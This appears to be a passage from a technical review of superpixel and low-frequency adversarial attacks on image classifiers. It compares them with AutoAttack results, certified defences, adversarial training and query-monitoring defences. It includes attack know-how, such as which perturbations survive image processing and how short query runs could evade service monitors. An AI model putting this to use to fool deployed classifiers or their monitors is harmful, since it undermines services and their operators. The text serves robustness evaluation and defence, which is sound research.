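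In *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) object to SLIC and similar algorithms because these algorithms follow edges that the classifier may ignore. In a photograph of a ship, SLIC cut the open sea into a grid. In a photograph of a person next to a car, it separated parts of the person, although the classifier was trained on STL-10, a ten-class dataset with no label for people.

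Their alternative builds segments from the classifier's activations. It enlarges the feature maps from several layers to the size of the image, which gives each pixel a list of activation values, and then groups pixels with similar lists. On the car photograph, a version with five groups put the person and the wheels in the same group.

Boubekki and colleagues infer that the network doesn't treat the person as a separate piece of relevant information. That is plausible, but the segments varied with the choice of layers, the number of groups and the random starting point of the grouping. With ten groups or different layers, the method gave the person a separate segment. It also produced many stray fragments on a vision transformer.

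Grouping the activations from many bird photographs produced a group that contained heads, tails, long feathers and eyes, but also a watermark. The importance of this group depended on the saliency method. In correctly classified images, its average saliency was higher than that of the other groups under LRP (0.328 against 0.182), but lower under a variant of Grad-CAM (0.367 against 0.428). Attacks guided by these two maps could therefore concentrate on different segments, even with the same network and the same borders. The watermark's presence in this group suggests that the network may use it to recognize birds, and removing it from the photographs would show whether the predictions depend on it.

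## What superpixel attacks imply for robustness

A superpixel attack can't do more damage than an ideal pixel-level attack with the same ℓ∞ budget of ε, because every segment-shaped perturbation within that budget is also a pixel-level perturbation within it. For example, if an image has four pixels in two segments, and each segment may change by +ε or −ε, there are four possible perturbations. All four are among the 16 available to an attacker who picks a sign for each pixel. A proof that a model resists every perturbation up to ε therefore covers superpixel attacks too.

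Such proofs exist for some small networks. RobustBench lists a five-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%. The network classifies this share of images correctly, and no perturbation within the budget can change those predictions. The best attacks so far leave its accuracy at 32.64%, so a new attack with the same budget, with or without superpixels, could lower that figure by at most 0.40 points. The network has little practical use, though, because it classifies only 44.73% of unattacked images correctly.

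Large classifiers usually come without a proof. Their robust accuracy, the share of images they still classify correctly under attack, is an estimate from attacks that may miss perturbations that exist. That leaves superpixels three ways to matter:

- They can make a limited search faster, so that it finds failures a slower search would miss.
- They can help a perturbation survive image processing that the attacker didn't plan for. (An ideal attacker would plan for it, and the containment argument then applies to the processing and the classifier together.)
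- They can come with a different budget, which the argument doesn't cover.

The difference in budget is easy to overlook because a concentrated perturbation can have a small ℓ2 norm and still change some pixels a lot. If one perturbation changes every value of a 224 × 224 image by one level out of 255, another with the same norm, spread evenly over only 2% of the values, changes each of those by about seven levels.

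| Perturbation | Values changed | Change to each value |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 150,528 | 1 level |
| Same ℓ2 norm, in 2% of the values | about 3,011 | 7.1 levels |
| Same ℓ1 norm, in 2% of the values | about 3,011 | 50 levels |

The factor is 1/√0.02 for the ℓ2 norm and 1/0.02 for the ℓ1 norm. The top row is well within an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and the other two rows exceed it.

SPARC's perturbations have an average ℓ2 norm of 2.622 in untargeted attacks. Spread evenly over a whole Inception v3 input, that is a change of 1.3 levels per value on the 0–255 scale, but if it is confined to 5% of the input, the change is 5.8 levels. Robust accuracy measured at 4/255 covers changes of at most 4 levels per value, so if SPARC fooled a model with such larger changes, that wouldn't contradict the model's score.

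### How far superpixels get compared with AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that the user doesn't need to tune. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench. The set includes versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. An image counts as robust only if every attack in the set fails on it.

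The RobustBench documentation gives a small example of the count, using 50 CIFAR-10 images and only two of the four attacks. The model classifies 46 images correctly. The first attack makes it misclassify 19 of them, leaving 27 correct. The second attack runs only on those 27 and causes one more error, so the robust accuracy is 26 out of 50, or 52%.

RobustBench applies the full set to hundreds of published models and ranks them by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. Two of the adversarially trained models that Oe and colleagues tested with Superpixel Attack allow a direct comparison. Both evaluations used 5,000 ImageNet images and ε = 4/255. The table shows the percentage of images each model classified correctly.

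| Model | No attack | Superpixel Attack, 1,000 queries | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-18 | 52.92 | 38.02 | 25.32 |
| Robust Swin-L | 78.92 | 70.10 | 59.56 |

Superpixel Attack lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by about 14.9 points, and AutoAttack lowered it by 27.6. For the Swin-L, the drops were 8.8 and 19.4 points. If the two sets of images are equally difficult, the black-box search found roughly half of the failures that AutoAttack found. This isn't a fair comparison of segments and pixels, since AutoAttack can use gradients and Superpixel Attack had only 1,000 queries. But treating the superpixel result as the model's robustness would overestimate it by more than ten points.

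A search without gradients can find failures that AutoAttack misses. One CIFAR-10 defence on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack, but 30 restarts of Square Attack and one run of a gradient attack lowered it to 7.40%. Superpixel Attack might find more failures in cases like this. A direct test would be to run it only on the images that the model still classifies correctly under AutoAttack and count how many the model then misclassifies.

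These were the leading models in the copies of the leaderboards from April and May 2026:

| Dataset and budget | Model | No attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, trained with a method called MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The ImageNet leader is only 0.12 points ahead of the Swin-L in the previous table, or six images out of 5,000.

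The leading models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both rank first because the scores for MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to an already trained model, were corrected downward. MeanSparse scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but a stronger evaluation lowered this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench records a similar drop, from 44.78% to 42.25%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still uses the uncorrected figure of 75.28% and names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

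### Smooth perturbations against defended models

A perturbation that is constant within large segments changes only at their borders, so most of it lies in the low frequencies. Research on low-frequency perturbations is therefore the closest thing to a test of whether segment-shaped changes have an advantage against defences.

Earlier work had found smooth perturbations effective. This could be because they have fewer free numbers to choose, which simplifies the search, or because the low frequencies themselves matter. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested these explanations using the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, and let the attack change only selected frequencies. The results pointed to the low frequencies themselves.

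The advantage was significant only against defended models. The best ImageNet defences tested were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended models. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defences' success depended largely on the assumption that adversarial perturbations have high frequencies. They also found that low-frequency perturbations are visible at ε = 16/255, the limit in a competition on adversarial attacks, so an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed may need a smaller ε for smooth changes.

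Searching a smaller space does help black-box attacks. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) reports that restricting existing attacks to low frequencies consistently cut the number of queries they needed by a factor of two to four. This is consistent with the result of Sharma and colleagues, which concerns why smooth perturbations work so well against defences, not how quickly an attack succeeds.

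Superpixel Attack's relative lead over Square Attack was much larger on a robust model than on a standard one. A simple explanation is that Square Attack already overturned 80% of the standard model's correct predictions, which left little room for improvement. Smoothness can't explain the lead, because squares with a single sign are just as smooth as superpixels.

Later work suggests that adversarial training changes which frequencies are harmful. In 2022, *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* compared a standard and an adversarially trained ImageNet model and found that perturbations made on the adversarially trained model had more low-frequency energy. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) merged frequency components of adversarial and natural images and found that the middle and high frequencies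 of the perturbation did most of the damage to standard models, while the low and middle frequencies did the damage to robust ones.

This doesn't hold equally for every standard network. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) examined PGD perturbations for a standard and an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 transformer on ImageNet. The standard model relied more on middle frequencies than the adversarially trained one, but less on high frequencies than a standard CIFAR-10 model. Results from CIFAR-10, which has small images and ten labels, may therefore exaggerate how fine-grained perturbations of ImageNet models are.

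Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, also fail under smooth perturbations. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) ran PGD on 400 samples with ε = 8/255, using low-frequency, high-frequency and unrestricted perturbations. All three were highly effective. The low-frequency attack had a success rate of 79.0% and changed 95.5% of predictions. The second figure is presumably higher because it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. Defending these models against only fine noise or only smooth changes would leave them vulnerable to the other.

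Making a model rely more on low frequencies isn't a reliable remedy either. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) compared networks that had become more robust through guidance from neural data with networks trained directly to favour low frequencies. The second group shifted much further towards low frequencies, but a low-frequency bias alone couldn't account for the robustness of the neurally guided networks.

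### Defences that process the image

Smoothing, compression and pooling rely on a perturbation differing from the photograph in its fine detail. A uniform change within a segment lacks that difference, which is why SAI-FGM survived pooling and moderate JPEG compression better than pixel-level noise did. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* reports that smooth perturbations could get past image transformations even when the attacker knew neither the model nor the defence.

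A test with ordinary pixel noise is therefore far too easy for a defence of this kind. A proper evaluation uses an adaptive attack, which is designed for the processing and the classifier as one system. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues restrict the models they accept in *RobustBench* for this reason. Models must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, give the same output every time for the same input, and contain no optimisation loop. Defences that break these rules often make gradients harder to use without making the model much more robust, although some come with real guarantees.

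Even accepted models can need a further check. A CIFAR-10 network based on differential equations had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a figure RobustBench flags as potentially unreliable. The best known attack lowers its accuracy to 64.20%. That seven-point gap is several times the average gain from superpixels on the 19 ImageNet models.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to find parameters θ that keep the loss low under the worst permitted perturbation:

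minimise over θ: the average of max J(x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximum in adversarial training is taken over all pixel-level perturbations within ε, including those that follow any segment shape. If training could compute this maximum exactly, adding superpixel attacks with the same ε to the training set would have no benefit.

Real training only approximates the maximum. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes four robust ImageNet models trained with just three PGD steps per image. One of them, a ResNet-101, classified 46.5% of a test sample correctly under 100 steps of PGD, but only 42.2% under AutoAttack. This clearly leaves room for attacks that the training didn't cover. These results don't show how many of those attacks could be built from segments. Smooth perturbations seem a sensible place to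 start looking, because low and middle frequencies do the most damage to robust models.

Superpixel attacks mainly challenge the assumption about the perturbation budget. A perturbation of seven levels in 2% of the image falls outside those used to train a model at 4/255. Some protection still carries over. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that replacing a transformer's first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a small stack of convolutions made ℓ∞-trained models more robust. The change helped even more against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training.

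Relying on this in general would be rash. *Auto-ART* (2026) summarises MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case across these attacks, accuracy fell below random guessing. The result depends on how strong the strongest attacks were, but it shows that a good score for a single norm guarantees little about robustness to other attacks.

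An image can change in ways that fall outside the budget without an attacker. Heavy fog, for example, also alters an image smoothly. Croce and colleagues report that on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in heavy fog, a standard model classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1% correctly. Adversarial training does help on corrupted CIFAR-10 images when results are averaged over many types of corruption, but fog is a bad case for it.

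### Certified defences against patches

A certified patch defence guarantees the label as long as the attacker changes only one compact region of limited size, whatever colours they use there.

One common defence against adversarial patches classifies many narrow strips of the image separately and takes a vote. Suppose a 224-pixel-wide image gives 224 vertical strips, each 19 pixels wide and starting one pixel further to the right, with the last ones wrapping round the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. If "dog" has 160 votes and "wolf" has 40, the patch can move at most 50 votes from "dog" to "wolf". That would leave 110 against 90, so no patch of this width can change the label.

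Suppose the same number of pixels instead forms four 16 × 16 segments that are far apart. Each overlaps 34 strips, so together they can influence 136 votes, and the guarantee no longer holds. It also doesn't hold for a single long segment, such as a band of sky across the whole picture, which overlaps every strip. An attack could still fail in either case.

The certificate covers a compact segment that fits inside a region of the certified size, even if the segment's colours change completely. Determining whether it covers a given superpixel attack therefore requires knowing the extent and number of the attack's segments, because the share of pixels changed isn't enough.

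Norm certificates have the opposite strengths. Randomised smoothing, which *Auto-ART* traces to Cohen and colleagues, gives a certified ℓ2 radius. The certificate covers any perturbation within that radius, wherever it lies and however concentrated it is, including the one that changes 2% of the values by seven levels. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ certificates would not normally cover a bright patch, because the patch's norm would be far too large.

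### Monitoring queries

An online service can also watch for black-box attacks in progress by comparing new queries with recent ones, and flag or block accounts that send too many near-copies. These attacks involve long runs of almost identical images, which ordinary customers rarely send.

Superpixel Attack fits the assumption of near-identical images very well. With 64 segments, an average segment has 784 pixels, and each trial flips the perturbation in one segment and one colour channel. One flip changes about 0.5% of the image's values, by eight levels each.

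The weaker assumption is that an attack must send many images. SPARC's reported average of 72 queries needs independent confirmation, but a monitor designed for attacks that use thousands of queries should at least be tested against short ones. A monitor also can't detect an attacker preparing a perturbation on another model. Monitoring can therefore supplement a robust classifier but not replace one.

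### Does relying less on the background help?

Classifiers use the background of an image as evidence, and concentrated perturbations sometimes fall there, so it seems natural to hope that a model trained to focus on the object would also be harder to attack.

The argument for this is sound if the model becomes truly insensitive to the background. In the earlier example, where the background contributes 1.5 times as much first-order gain as the object, an attacker who lost the background would need 2.5 times the ε to raise the loss by the same amount. Dai and colleagues' experiment on Inception v3 suggests that attacks through the background are worth preventing, because their search succeeded on 78.2% of images without changing the salient region. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that models learn brittle patterns because these predict the label, removing the link between background and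 label should also remove one reason to learn such patterns.

Training against background reliance usually has a weaker effect, however. A typical approach would paste objects onto random backgrounds, so that grass stops being evidence for "dog". The model learns to ignore ordinary grass, but the training doesn't force it to ignore a faint pattern an attacker adds to the grass. The classifier in the earlier lawn example already gives ordinary grass no weight, yet the lawn is still the easiest place to attack.

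The experiments mostly point the same way:

- When Dai and colleagues confined the search to the salient region, it succeeded on 93.6% of images. Closing off the background completely would have left the network nearly as easy to fool.
- Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to depend less on backgrounds. Accuracy hasn't brought robustness with it, since the standard ResNet-50 on RobustBench classifies 76.52% of images correctly and 0.00% under AutoAttack.
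- In the RIVAL10 tests, adversarial training made ResNets less sensitive to noise on the object relative to noise on the background. These models became more robust without a shift of sensitivity towards the object.

On the present evidence, relying less on the background helps models recognise objects in unusual places but is a poor defence against adversarial attacks. None of these studies, however, trained two otherwise identical models, one on images with shuffled backgrounds, and compared them under AutoAttack. That experiment could change this conclusion, particularly if it combined shuffled backgrounds with adversarial training.

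Robustness doesn't guarantee that a model will classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two robust classifiers assign different labels with high confidence, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers in the study matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials, about chance, whereas the majority choice among the other participants matched them on at least 85.0%.

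The result is at chance partly because the two models disagree on every image. Exactly one of them matches any given answer, so the average over all four has to be about 50%. A fairer figure comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So a concentrated perturbation on a robust model may be larger and smoother than one on a standard model without being a better guide to what a person would call the object.

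### What a robustness report should state

Many of the disputes over superpixel results come down to missing numbers. A useful report would include the following:

1. **Norms.** Give the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of the perturbations as well as the budget, along with the input size. Averages can hide a few very large changes, so the maximum or the distribution should be there too.
2. **Area.** State the share of pixels changed, how many separate segments they form and how far these extend. Say whether a saliency map or the attack itself chose them.
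3. **Queries.** Count everything, including queries for ranking segments and queries on images where the attack failed. Report the median next to the mean, and the limit.
4. **Clean errors.** Give accuracy before and after the attack on the same images, so that readers can compute the share of correct predictions overturned. For a defended model, add the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture. Bunzel found that 30 robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unattacked images than their ordinary counterparts, with individual differences from 20.5 points worse to 0.4 points better.
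5. **Sample.** State the number of images and repeat the attack with several random seeds. The robust Swin-L scored 62.3% under AutoAttack on the 1,000 images that Reznik and colleagues cite and 59.56% on RobustBench's 5,000. With 1,000 images, sampling alone gives an uncertainty of about three points either way.
6. **A pixel-level reference.** Run AutoAttack with the same norm and ε, and an adaptive attack if the system has any defence beyond training. If the superpixel attack flips images that the reference leaves intact, report how many, because those are the failures that the standard evaluation missed.
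7. **Random segments.** Give the success rate of the same attack on random segments, matched for area, norms and queries as in the control described earlier.
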